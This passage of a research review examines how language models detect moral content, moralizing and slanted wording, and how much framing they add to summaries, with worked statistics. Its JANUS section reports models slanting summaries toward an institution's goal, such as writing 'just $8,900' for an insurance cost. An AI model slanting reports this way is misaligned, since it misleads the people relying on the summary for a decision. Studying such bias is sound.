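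With the longer prompt, the model found moral content in 79% of the comments that supposedly had none, yet it missed sanctity in 43% of the comments labelled for it. These errors can occur together because a model may detect that a comment is moral but assign it to the wrong foundation. The prompt also matters, since the longer one doubled the false alarms for moral content in general.

Part of the result comes from the labels. The Reddit annotators used a category called "thin morality" for moral judgments that fit no particular foundation, and Skórski and Landowska counted those comments as having no foundation. A model that flagged "What he did was just wrong" could therefore be scored as raising a false alarm. DeBERTa had the advantage of training on the same annotators' labels. The comparison with DeBERTa is also only approximate, because its published miss rate of 22.1% is inconsistent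 with its reported recall of 0.862.

Skorski and Landowska reached a much more favourable conclusion in a second paper, *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), in which they tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on more than 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news passages. On individual moral foundations, the models missed 19.4% of cases on average, compared with 52.7% for human annotators. The models raised more false alarms, at 16.1% compared with 10.1%.

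Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both comparisons, and its results on the same collection of Reddit comments differ enormously. It missed 69.5% of the comments about sanctity in the comparison with DeBERTa, using the simple prompt, but 7.9% in the later one. The main reason is how the researchers decided which comments were really about sanctity. In the comparison with DeBERTa, a comment counted if even one annotator said so. The later paper instead estimates how reliable each annotator is and weighs their votes accordingly. The probability that a text belongs to a category *k* is proportional to

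*π*ₖ × *θ*₁ × *θ*₂ × … × *θ*ⱼ

where *π*ₖ is how common the category is, and each *θ* is the probability that one annotator would give the answer they gave if the text did belong to it.

Suppose that 30% of comments invoke loyalty, and that each of three annotators flags 60% of those comments and 5% of the others. One annotator flags a comment and two do not. If it invokes loyalty, the product is 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.0288. If it doesn't, the product is 0.70 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0316. The probability that it invokes loyalty is therefore 0.0288 / (0.0288 + 0.0316), or about 48%. Under the rule that one vote is enough, a model that left this comment unflagged would be wrong, but under the newer method it would have about a 52% chance of being right.

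The newer method is fairer to ambiguous texts, but it probably overstates the models' performance. Skorski and Landowska added each language model to the calculation as another annotator, so its own answers helped set the standard it was judged by. The Reddit comments had only about three human labels each, so the model's answers had considerable influence. To check the results, an independent expert reviewed selected posts in which a model had found much more moral content than the annotators, and agreed with the model in most cases. Because the review covered only such posts, it could not show what the models had missed.

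The two papers agree more closely on how well models detect whether a Reddit comment has any moral content. The later one measures this with balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on comments with moral content and the accuracy on those without. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 74%, DeepSeek-V3 68% and Llama 4 Maverick 62%, while the average annotator scored 75%. The models outperformed people at identifying particular moral foundations, but not at separating moral from non-moral comments.

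### A value, a demand and a link

*The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) defines moralizing as using a moral value to support a demand that someone act, refrain from acting or take a position. One example is "We should all stop eating meat because it causes unnecessary suffering to animals." The demand can be implicit, as when someone complains that women still earn less than men although the constitution guarantees equality. A report that researchers collected data on child poverty is not moralizing, because it mentions a moral problem but contains no demand.

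This definition is narrower than moral evaluation. "The emperor was cruel" is a moral judgment of someone long dead, but it would count as moralizing only if annotators read a demand into it.

Becker and colleagues used a list of about 3,000 moral words to find five-sentence passages in German newspapers, parliamentary debates, books and Wikipedia discussions. Two annotators with a background in linguistics judged whether each of the 11,503 passages was moralizing, and an expert settled disagreements. The annotators agreed well (κ = 0.71). Only 21% of the passages were moralizing, even though every passage contained a word from the list. Annotators then marked the values, the demands and the people or groups involved. They found that 47% of the demands were implicit.

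Five language models then classified the test passages using seven prompts. One prompt gave minimal instructions, and the others added combinations of detailed definitions, step-by-step reasoning, ten examples, the annotators' manual and a request to explain the answer. The table shows the average F1 for moralizing and other passages.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere Command A | 0.55 | 0.78 |
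| Llama 4 Scout | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Every model scored lowest with the minimal prompt, presumably because "moralizing" has a looser meaning in everyday speech. Examples improved scores less reliably than definitions did. Adding ten examples to the step-by-step prompt raised Llama's score from 0.69 to 0.75 but lowered Mistral's from 0.68 to 0.62.

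People given the same detailed instructions also disagreed. On a subset of 150 passages, two student assistants labeled 23–24% as moralizing, three experts averaged 38%, and the models averaged 59%. In the corpus, 49% of those passages are labeled moralizing, which is more than the experts found, even though one of them led the project. A model's score therefore depends partly on whose threshold for moralizing the researchers use.

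When a model called a passage moralizing but most annotators disagreed, the passage often used words such as "duty" or "responsibility" descriptively or in a quotation. Models that missed a moralizing passage had usually overlooked an implicit demand. Of the passages that at least 80% of the annotators and at least 80% of the models called moralizing, 90% contained five or more moral words, compared with 25% of those that both groups rejected. A neutral report on a dispute about duties and rights is therefore at particular risk of being wrongly labeled as moralizing.

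## How well do current language models tell neutral wording from slanted wording?

To test whether language models can recognize slanted wording, researchers compare the models' labels with people's, or reword a text without changing its facts and check whether the model judges the events differently. On Wikipedia sentences, models label slant only modestly better than chance, and rewording changes a good share of their judgments.

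### Labelling Wikipedia edits

Ashkinaze and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5, Mistral Medium and GPT-4 to label sentences from the Wiki Neutrality Corpus as "biased" or "neutral" and explain why. The corpus pairs sentences that Wikipedia editors found slanted with the editors' rewrites. One version of the prompt gave no definition of neutrality, a second quoted Wikipedia's policy, and a third also described the kinds of biased language in the corpus. They tested each version with and without ten labelled examples on the same topic. This made 18 conditions, each with 300 sentences, half originals and half rewrites.

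The models averaged 58% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The best combination, GPT-4 with the policy and no examples, reached about 64%. Neither the policy nor the examples made a statistically significant difference to any model's accuracy. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help, nor did using a program to search for better prompts.

ChatGPT 3.5 called too many sentences biased (83% without examples in the prompt and 59% with them), while Mistral Medium called too many neutral. GPT-4's errors were split about evenly between the two. All three received the same sentences and instructions, so these differences must come from the models.

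Most sentences were either easy for nearly every model and prompt or hard for nearly all of them. The easy ones usually contained an obviously subjective word, such as "brilliant" in a sentence about a character in a novel. Models also made mistakes by relying on such words. One sentence reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4 flagged it for stating an opinion as a fact, even though the sentence attributed the opinion to the advertisement, as Wikipedia's policy requires.

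Ahamed, Wang and Matthews (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Bias Detection on Wikipedia*, tested newer models on 400 sentences from the same corpus, 201 biased and 199 neutral. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both from 2025, and the older Claude 3 Haiku. When told only to classify each sentence, Sonnet 4.5 labeled 378 of the 400 neutral and got 51.75% right. When the prompt explained Wikipedia's policy rule by rule, it got 69% right, the best result in the study. Adding examples to that prompt lowered the score to 67%, a difference that could easily be chance.

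The rise from 64% to 69% between the two studies is weak evidence that models have improved. Ashkinaze and colleagues' neutral sentences were rewrites of disputed ones, which is why many differed from a biased sentence by only a word or two. Ahamed and colleagues used sentences that editors had left alone, which may be easier to tell apart from biased ones.

Ahamed and colleagues also used keywords to sort the sentences by kind of writing. The model did worst on medical prose, where it contradicted the label in 64% of cases, compared with 27% for political writing. But that 64% is nine of only 14 sentences. If the model had matched the label on three more of them, its error rate would have been lower for medical prose than for business writing, where it got five of 11 wrong.

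### Better judgment or a lower threshold?

Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 51.75% to 69%. The policy may have helped the model tell slanted sentences from neutral ones, or it may only have made the model more likely to label a sentence "biased". A model that almost never uses that label scores close to 50% on a balanced test, however well it can tell the sentences apart.

Psychologists separate these two things with signal detection theory. Suppose the model forms an impression of how slanted each sentence is and says "biased" whenever that impression passes a threshold. The measure *d*′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average impression of biased sentences and the average impression of neutral ones, in standard deviations:

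*d*′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is another name for recall, and the false alarm rate is the share of neutral sentences that the model flags. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A *d*′ of 0 means that the model can't tell slanted sentences from neutral ones. With the best threshold, a *d*′ of 1 gives 69% accuracy on a balanced test and a *d*′ of 2 gives 84%.

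The precision and recall that Ahamed and colleagues published are enough to recover the counts in the table and to calculate *d*′ from them.

| Model and prompt | Biased sentences flagged (of 201) | Neutral sentences flagged (of 199) | Accuracy | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, bare instruction | 15 | 7 | 51.75% | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, policy explained | 137 | 60 | 69.0% | 0.99 |
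| Claude Haiku 4.5, bare instruction | 87 | 34 | 63.0% | 0.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, policy explained | 138 | 75 | 65.5% | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, bare instruction | 122 | 89 | 58.0% | 0.40 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, policy explained | 178 | 151 | 56.5% | 0.50 |

The policy changed both Sonnet 4.5's threshold and its discrimination. With its original *d*′ of 0.37 and the best possible threshold, Sonnet 4.5 would have scored about 57%. So about 5.5 points of its 17-point gain come from relaxing a very strict threshold, and the other 12 or so come from better discrimination. For Haiku 4.5, the policy changed only the threshold. Haiku 4.5 flagged many more sentences, both neutral and slanted, and its *d*′ stayed at about 0.8.

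The estimate for Sonnet 4.5 is rough because the model flagged only 22 sentences with the bare instruction. Treating the two runs as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 1.1 for the increase in *d*′. The calculation also assumes that the model's impressions vary as much among biased sentences as among neutral ones. If they varied about a third less among biased sentences, a change of threshold alone could produce both of Sonnet 4.5's results. Haiku 4.5's results fit the assumption of equal variation well, which gives some reason to accept it for Sonnet 4.5 too.

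We can't tell from the prompts which part of the policy helped. Besides the rules, they included an instruction to act as an expert Wikipedia editor and the statement that "even slight violations should be classified as biased", which directly requests a lower threshold. A short statement of the policy, with the same request, had already raised Sonnet 4.5's *d*′ to 0.95, so the longer explanations added almost nothing. Researchers could separate the effects of the rules and the request about slight violations by testing each without the other.

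### Are the labels at fault?

Some of the labels behind these scores may be wrong, since each reflects a single editor's decision at one moment. That editor could also read the whole article, whereas the model gets only one sentence.

The editor's version may also be slanted. In one example from Ashkinaze and colleagues, a sentence said that a clinic offering herbal medicine "can treat" many conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", which makes a stronger claim that the medicine works. The corpus labels the new version neutral, but a model could reasonably call it biased. In an article about a wrestler, the editor kept the word "gimmick", which GPT-4 removed. "Gimmick" sounds dismissive to outsiders, but in wrestling it is the ordinary word for a performer's character.

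Neutral and slanted wording can be hard to tell apart even in carefully hand-labelled examples. *Subjective Multi-Bias Detection with Large Language Models* (Li and Zhu, 2026) uses a corpus of Wikipedia edits that people had annotated for type of bias. One sentence labelled as biased says that parents in Worcester founded a school because they wanted "a rigorous education for their children". The paper's program, built on the 2023 model Llama 2, found no bias in it. It is hard to tell from the sentence alone whether "rigorous" is the writer's praise or a report of what the parents wanted.

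Ashkinaze and colleagues tested how much wrong labels might affect the models' measured accuracy. They switched a random 5.6% of the "biased" labels to "neutral", matching the noise Pryzant and colleagues had found in a hand check, and recalculated accuracy. Over 1,000 repetitions, average accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.4%. But they didn't change any "neutral" labels, so the test doesn't account for rewrites that are labeled neutral but still slanted.

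A simple calculation gives a better idea of the possible effect. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong, and the model's mistakes are unrelated to the labelling mistakes, a model with true accuracy *a* will appear to have an accuracy of

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

Sonnet 4.5's measured accuracy was 69%. If 5.6% of the labels were wrong, its true accuracy would be 71%. It would be 74% if 10% were wrong, and 82% if 20% were wrong. So Sonnet 4.5 could be a fairly good detector, but only if labelling errors are several times more common than the hand check found.

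Models score higher on some other labels. On the BABE news sentences, which trained annotators labelled for bias, *MABPD*'s group of cooperating programs reached a macro F1 of 0.834 using Llama 3.3 70B, with no training on the labels. Its precision and recall imply a *d*′ of about 2.0, twice Sonnet 4.5's best on Wikipedia, although Llama 3.3 is the older model. Part of the difference comes from the method, since F1 fell by up to 10.6 points when the researchers removed the stage in which the programs debate their answers. Partisan news also probably contains more blatant slant than an encyclopedia.

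A high score on one set of labels may not carry over to another. Fahs, Berjawi and Khatoun (2026), in *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection*, trained BERT and three related models on BABE, and the best reached a macro F1 of 0.85. The models' scores fell by 15 to 21 points on BASIL, Fan and colleagues' corpus. BASIL also counts slant by choice of facts, so the test changed both the definition of bias and the articles.

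People aren't consistent with themselves either. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three annotators rated 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). Correlations between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.53 to 0.63. Four months later, two of them rated 250 of the texts again, most of which the researchers had picked because the first ratings clashed. Their new scores correlated with their earlier ones at only 0.58 and 0.42.

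GPT-5's ratings of the same texts agreed with the annotators' about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. But the model tended to treat a quoted opinion as the text's own, much as GPT-4 did with the advertisement about Obama. Labeling errors don't explain this mistake, because a judgment attributed to someone else is descriptive.

### Finding the slanted passage

In *BAIT* (October 2026), Fettach and De Bie tested six more recent models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Mistral Medium 3.5. The models had to find passages in 50 news articles that exploit readers' mental shortcuts, such as by repeating a claim until it seems true, telling one victim's story, or offering an expert's title in place of evidence. Two trained annotators had marked the articles, and a third person had settled the final labels.

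The models came close to human agreement on which of nine such devices an article contained, but they were much worse at locating the passages that contained them. The best model had an F1 of 0.22 on this task, compared with 0.50 between the two annotators.

The models also marked the devices with the most obvious cues too often. On average, they marked an undue emphasis on the negative in 39 of the 50 articles, compared with 23 in the final labels, and misplaced appeals to authority in 30, compared with 19. Quoting an expert counts as a misplaced appeal only if the article gives no evidence for what the expert says, so a reader has to check the rest of the article. Most of the passages the models wrongly marked did contain the cue, such as a quoted expert, which suggests that the models react to the cue without making this check.

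The task involves more than finding evaluation, since repeated claims made up 57% of the marked passages and a writer can repeat a claim without judging anyone. The annotators also had different thresholds, since one found undue negativity in 24 articles and the other in 11. Still, the pattern resembles GPT-4's response to "hypocrite", so it is unclear whether newer models avoid it.

### The same dispute, told differently

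Labels matter less if researchers compare a model's answers with one another. If a model's verdicts depend on what people did rather than how someone describes it, two accounts of the same facts should get the same verdict.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested this with 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways, which fall into three groups:

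- Surface edits delete a sentence, change a trivial detail or add an irrelevant one.
- Changes of point of view retell the story without the forum's jargon, in the first person or in a neutral third person.
- Persuasive edits add a sentence such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" or "I don't think I did anything wrong here."

Four other models then gave one of five verdicts: the narrator was at fault, the other party was, both were, neither was, or there was not enough information to decide. A verdict "flipped" if it differed from the model's most common verdict over three runs on the original post. Because models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt, the researchers also counted how often those three runs did not all give the same verdict.

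| Model | Original runs not unanimous | Flips: surface edits | Flips: point of view | Flips: persuasive edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits do little beyond this random variation, because 7.5% is below 8.3%. But the two figures don't measure the same thing. Three runs have more chances to disagree than one new answer has to differ from the usual verdict. If a post's verdicts vary between two options, a single rerun would flip only a third to two-thirds as often as three runs fail to be unanimous, or about 3% to 6% of the time overall. Surface edits therefore probably do have a small effect. For GPT-4.1, they flipped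 almost twice as many verdicts as even the more generous baseline. Some of these edits weren't trivial, either. One deleted the narrator's height and weight from a dispute about body image.

The persuasive edits are harder to interpret because some of them add evidence. A narrator who admits "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" has told the model something relevant. Adding that other people blamed the narrator had the largest effect, raising the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 points. Protesting innocence backfired, raising that share by 1.9 points.

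Changes of point of view come closest to testing neutral wording, because the instructions for the third-person version asked for "clear and neutral language". That version changed 27.3% of verdicts, mostly from blaming one party to blaming both or neither. Two people checked 100 altered posts, covering all kinds of alteration, and agreed that every one preserved the central conflict. But the researchers acknowledge that retelling a post in the third person can change how deliberate an act seems or how close the people seem to each other.

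Another flaw in the design is that the models received a different question and different answer labels with the retold versions. For the original posts, they chose from the forum's own labels, while for the third-person versions they chose from labels such as "Main_At_Fault". Changing the question can change many verdicts even when the story stays the same. On 100 unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the task, changed 22.5%. The new question and labels could therefore account for much of the 24.3%. A cleaner test would use one question and one set of labels throughout.

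Models built to reason at length before answering also had this problem. In a smaller test of the same kind, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and a version of Claude with extended thinking changed 19.4% of their verdicts overall.

Changes in wording flipped verdicts most often in the least clear disputes, where people are most likely to want a second opinion. Initial verdicts that no one was at fault flipped 54% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts against the other party.

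### Headlines

Flusberg and Holmes (2024), in *Linguistic Framing in Large Language Models*, tested leading models of the time on versions of experiments in which word choice, metaphor or grammar had swayed people. The models showed some of the same effects but not others.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on news with four Chinese models: DeepSeek-v4-flash, MiMo-v2.5-pro, Dots3-note-preview and LongCat-2.0. They wrote five headlines for each of 30 real and 30 invented events. One was a plain report, and each of the other four used a negative verb, emotional wording with an approximate number, a positive angle or the passive voice. The models rated how misleading each headline was and, separately, how severe the event was, both on five-point scales.

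All four models recognized slant, rating the negative and emotional headlines as more misleading than the plain one. The 20 human raters reacted to the negative verb in the same way. But the emotional headlines also led the models to rate the event itself 0.65 to 0.88 points more severe, and the positive ones led them to rate it 0.34 to 0.52 points less severe. A model can therefore recognize that a headline is misleading and still be influenced by it when judging the event.

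Part of that influence may be reasonable. If a headline is all a reader has, strong wording is some evidence that something serious happened, and the emotional headlines also presented the number differently. Zhou and Zhang therefore repeated the test with the full article attached. Adding the article reduced the effect on severity by 54% to 80%, depending on the model, but did not eliminate it in any model. The remaining effect is harder to defend, because the article gave the models the facts. Zhou and Zhang did not calculate margins of error that allow for differences between events, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

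Giving a model more information doesn't always make its choices less sensitive to wording. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same risky choice in terms of gains or losses and lets a model read up to four cards of further information before choosing. In most of the six models, access to the cards narrowed the gap between the choices made under the two descriptions, but rarely to within the 10-point limit set in advance. In two models, the gap was larger when they could read more cards.

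## How much judgment do models add when they report facts given to them?

If a researcher gives a model the facts and asks for a report, any judgment in the report comes either from the source or from the model. This makes added judgment easier to measure than in open-ended writing, where nobody can list the facts the model left out. Researchers have compared such reports with human summaries of the same articles, with the source text, or with a second report that the same model wrote under a different instruction.

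### Compared with human summaries

Pastorino and Moosavi labeled 15,499 summaries of BBC News articles for framing, using their three-model vote. The summaries came from 27 systems, ranging from small models such as BART to GPT-4, Claude and Llama. Each summary was meant to be a single sentence, so a system had to select the most important information. For one article, the human summary reported that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat in burgers and sausages in South Africa. One system wrote instead that the country had been "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products. That summary omits the animals and adds a judgment about how serious the affair was.

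The vote makes mistakes, so Pastorino and Moosavi did not simply report the share of summaries it flagged. They used the expert's check to correct it, counting each flagged summary as 0.778 and each unflagged one as 0.163, the shares in which the expert had found framing. A system's framing rate is the average of these weights. If the vote flags 60% of a system's summaries, the rate is

0.60 × 0.778 + 0.40 × 0.163 = 0.53

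or 53%. A system with no flagged summaries would still get a rate of 16%, and one with nothing but flagged summaries would get 78%, so every rate must lie between these two figures. The weights also shrink the differences between systems, because a gap of 10 percentage points in flagged summaries becomes a gap of about 6 points. The real differences are probably larger than the published rates suggest. For a system that rarely frames anything, more of the vote's flags would be false alarms than in the pooled sample that supplied the weights.

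Human summaries had a framing rate of about 53% for political news and 31% for health and science. Nearly all the larger models exceeded the human rate on politics, and many exceeded it on health and science. The weights imply that the vote flagged about 60% of the human summaries of political news, so the human standard also contains a lot of framing. A higher rate doesn't necessarily mean more moral judgment, since a summary can count as framed without making a moral judgment.

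Small models often had lower framing rates than people, but Pastorino and Moosavi attribute this partly to poor writing, since a garbled sentence can't convey much of an interpretation. Within the same model family, larger versions framed slightly less, so size does not seem to be the main cause of framing. Models trained on human summaries from the same BBC collection had rates 8 to 19 points lower than their counterparts without that training. Some of the extra framing may therefore be a matter of style that training on plainer writing can remove.

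These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the summaries came from two collections published in 2024. Length could explain part of the gap between the larger models and people. Pastorino and Moosavi report that framed texts averaged 147 words and unframed ones 83, but these figures look more like character counts, since the "growing scandal" sentence has only 18 words. Length correlated only weakly with framing (0.19), but the comparison of systems doesn't adjust for it.

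### Compared with the source

A human summary may add or remove judgment too, so another approach is to compare the model's summary with the text it summarizes. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, did this for 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews from NPR and CNN. GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers counted a change of framing if the two labels differed.

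Four models wrote the summaries. On the reviews, three of them changed the label in about 15% of cases, and Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, changed it in 34.5%. On the interviews, the rates ranged from 22% to 26%. These rates include both summaries that became more positive or negative and summaries that became neutral. The table separates the two and omits the few summaries that switched between positive and negative.

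| Model | Reviews: neutral to positive or negative | Reviews: positive or negative to neutral | Interviews: neutral to positive or negative | Interviews: positive or negative to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.1% | 11.3% | 11.5% | 13.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.4% | 9.9% | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.9% | 9.5% | 10.6% | 11.2% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 2.4% | 28.1% | 9.9% | 15.5% |

Every model removed feeling more often than it added any. The difference was large on the reviews, where most of the feeling removed was praise. Phi-3 Mini's high total therefore mainly reflects feeling it removed. About one in ten interview summaries made a neutral source positive or, more often, negative.

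Even these figures may be too high, because the labels contain errors. In a separate check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. If its mistakes on a review and on the summary were unrelated, the two labels would differ about 15% of the time even when the summary changed nothing. These mistakes probably tend to coincide, which would lower that rate. Still, labelling error could account for much of the 15% that three of the models scored on reviews, although Phi-3 Mini's 34.5% is too high to explain this way. Alessa and colleagues did not check the labels on interviews.

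One of their examples shows how a fair summary can count as a change. A reviewer liked a Samsung tablet's apps and appearance, complained about its storage, battery and speakers, and sent it back. GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary mentions the good apps, the main complaints and the return. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, but a reader of either would learn that the customer was disappointed.

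Prompting models to keep the original sentiment had mixed results. On the reviews, it lowered Phi-3 Mini's rate from 34.5% to 25.5% but raised Llama 3.2 3B's from 14.9% to 24.0%. Alessa and colleagues also tried making negative words less likely as the model wrote. This gave Llama 3 8B its lowest rate on the reviews (13.6%, down from 14.5%) but raised its rate on the interviews from 21.9% to 24.9%. Suppressing negative words is also risky because an accurate summary of a critical source should be critical too.

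### The same facts under two instructions

Neither comparison shows what happens when the model is given a goal that could slant its report, such as getting people to take out a bank's loans. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested the effect of such a goal in 160 invented scenarios, 20 in each of eight fields such as finance, healthcare and law. In each scenario, someone has a decision to make, and the model receives six facts about it in shuffled order. Three favour the choice that an institution wants and three count against it, but the facts are not labelled to show which is which.

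Each model summarized the same facts twice, and only the system message changed. The neutral message asked for a concise summary to support the person's decision, using only the facts provided. The other gave the model a role and stated what the institution wanted. In a scenario about health insurance, for example, the model was an enrolment specialist whose programme wanted the summary to increase enrolment. None of the instructions told the model to mislead anyone.

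In the insurance scenario, the neutral summary gave the most a family would pay in a year as $8,900. The summary with the goal changed this to "just $8,900", described the plan's exclusion of ordinary out-of-network care as an "emergency safety net", and included an instruction to enrol that day. Both summaries included all six facts. A check for missing or false facts would have found only one problem in the second summary, an unsupported claim that the network restriction kept premiums low.

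Giannouris and colleagues calculated five scores for each summary:

| Measure | Score for one summary |
|---|---|
| Selection | Share of the favourable facts included, minus the share of the adverse facts included |
| Emphasis | Amount of text on favourable facts minus the amount on adverse facts, divided by the total |
| Ordering | Share of favourable–adverse pairs in which the favourable fact comes first (a tie counts as half) |
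| Lost numbers | Share of the numbers in the source that the summary omits |
| Framing | Average rating of the wording of each fact: 1 if it favours the goal, 0 if neutral, −1 if it works against the goal |

The result for each measure is the score with the goal minus the score without it. If the neutral summary includes all six facts, its selection score is 3/3 − 3/3 = 0. If the summary with the goal drops one adverse fact, its score is 3/3 − 2/3 = 0.33, so the result is +0.33. Subtracting the neutral score keeps a model's ordinary habits, such as always putting costs last, from counting as an effect of the goal.

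The table gives the average changes for the 12 versions tested. "Reasoning" means that the model worked through the task at length before answering.

| Model | Selection | Emphasis | Ordering | Lost numbers | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
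| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 14B, reasoning | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
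| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

With a goal, every model worded the facts more favourably. The average framing change was 0.20, equivalent to moving one description in five up a step, such as from neutral to favourable. Every model also put favourable facts earlier, though the shift for GPT-5.4 Mini was small enough to be due to chance. The average ordering change was 0.11, equivalent to swapping one of the nine possible pairs so that the favourable fact comes first. Seven of the 12 versions showed a statistically significant change in emphasis.

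Reasoning had no consistent effect on the slant, increasing it in DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 14B but reducing it slightly in Qwen3 32B. The scenario's field mattered more than reasoning did. The slant was strongest in scenarios about media, workplaces and finance, where promotional writing is common, and close to zero for most models in legal scenarios.

### Why the models left so little out

The models almost never omitted adverse facts. They included 99.6% of them without a goal and 98.5% with one. The share of summaries that left out at least one fact rose from 3% to 7% with a goal, but the missing fact was sometimes favourable. This looks very different from the news articles that Fan and colleagues studied, where most slant came from the choice of information.

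The test's design probably explains much of the difference. Six short facts fit easily into a summary, so a model has little need to drop any. A reporter with 50 facts and space for ten has to leave most out, and can favour one side without anyone noticing. The near-zero selection scores therefore don't show that models would choose facts evenly when summarizing a long document. A test with 50 facts and a strict word limit would measure that better.

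### How much of this is added judgment?

JANUS measures the difference between two summaries, and the neutral one may contain judgments of its own. In the insurance example, the neutral summary ended by calling the $8,900 limit "high" and the family's share of the costs "unpredictable", though neither word was in the facts. A model that added the same amount of criticism or praise under both instructions would score zero.

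The summary written with the goal also did roughly what the instruction asked. A person hired to increase enrolment would probably write "just $8,900" too, while knowing that "just" is not part of the fact. So the results show how readily models slant a report for an institution, but not whether they can tell description from evaluation. Readers of such a summary face the same problem either way, because it is presented as help with a decision.

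The two system messages set different goals, and only the neutral one also told the model to use nothing but the facts provided. When Giannouris and colleagues deleted that instruction and repeated the neutral condition with two small models, the framing change stayed almost the same. The ordering change shrank from 0.09 to 0.07 for Qwen3 8B and to 0.05 for Llama 3.1 8B, so the difference in instructions explains some of the reordering but not the favourable wording.

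The measured size of the framing change also depends on which model rates the wording. The original judge, Qwen3 8B, agreed with a human check on 79 of 100 cases (κ = 0.69). When Llama 3.1 70B was the judge instead, the measured change rose from 0.185 to 0.294 for summaries by Qwen3 8B and from 0.234 to 0.315 for those by Llama 3.1 8B. The shift was in the same direction with both judges, so its direction is a safer conclusion than its size.

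Readers noticed the slant in the worst cases, though not reliably. Two people compared the 25 highest-scoring and 25 lowest-scoring pairs of summaries in the study, without knowing which summary in each pair had the goal. They judged that the summary with the goal gave a more favourable impression than the facts warranted in 56% of their judgments of the high-scoring pairs, compared with 14% for the low-scoring ones. The figure for a typical pair is presumably somewhere in between.

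### A warning in the prompt

Giannouris and colleagues also tested a safeguard, partly inspired by Alessa and colleagues. They kept the institution's goal but added an instruction to cover every fact and not to "soften or amplify" any benefit, cost or risk. The table shows the change from the neutral summary with and without this instruction.

| Model | Condition | Emphasis | Ordering | Framing |
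|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Goal | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 8B | Goal and warning | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Goal | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Goal and warning | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The warning removed nearly two-thirds of the framing change in both models. The benefit was much clearer than in Alessa and colleagues' study, perhaps because the warning in JANUS had a specific instruction to counteract. The models in their study had no such instruction, and most of the changes were losses of feeling. The JANUS test covers only two small models, and an institution that wants a favourable summary has little reason to add such a warning.

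### News answers from AI assistants

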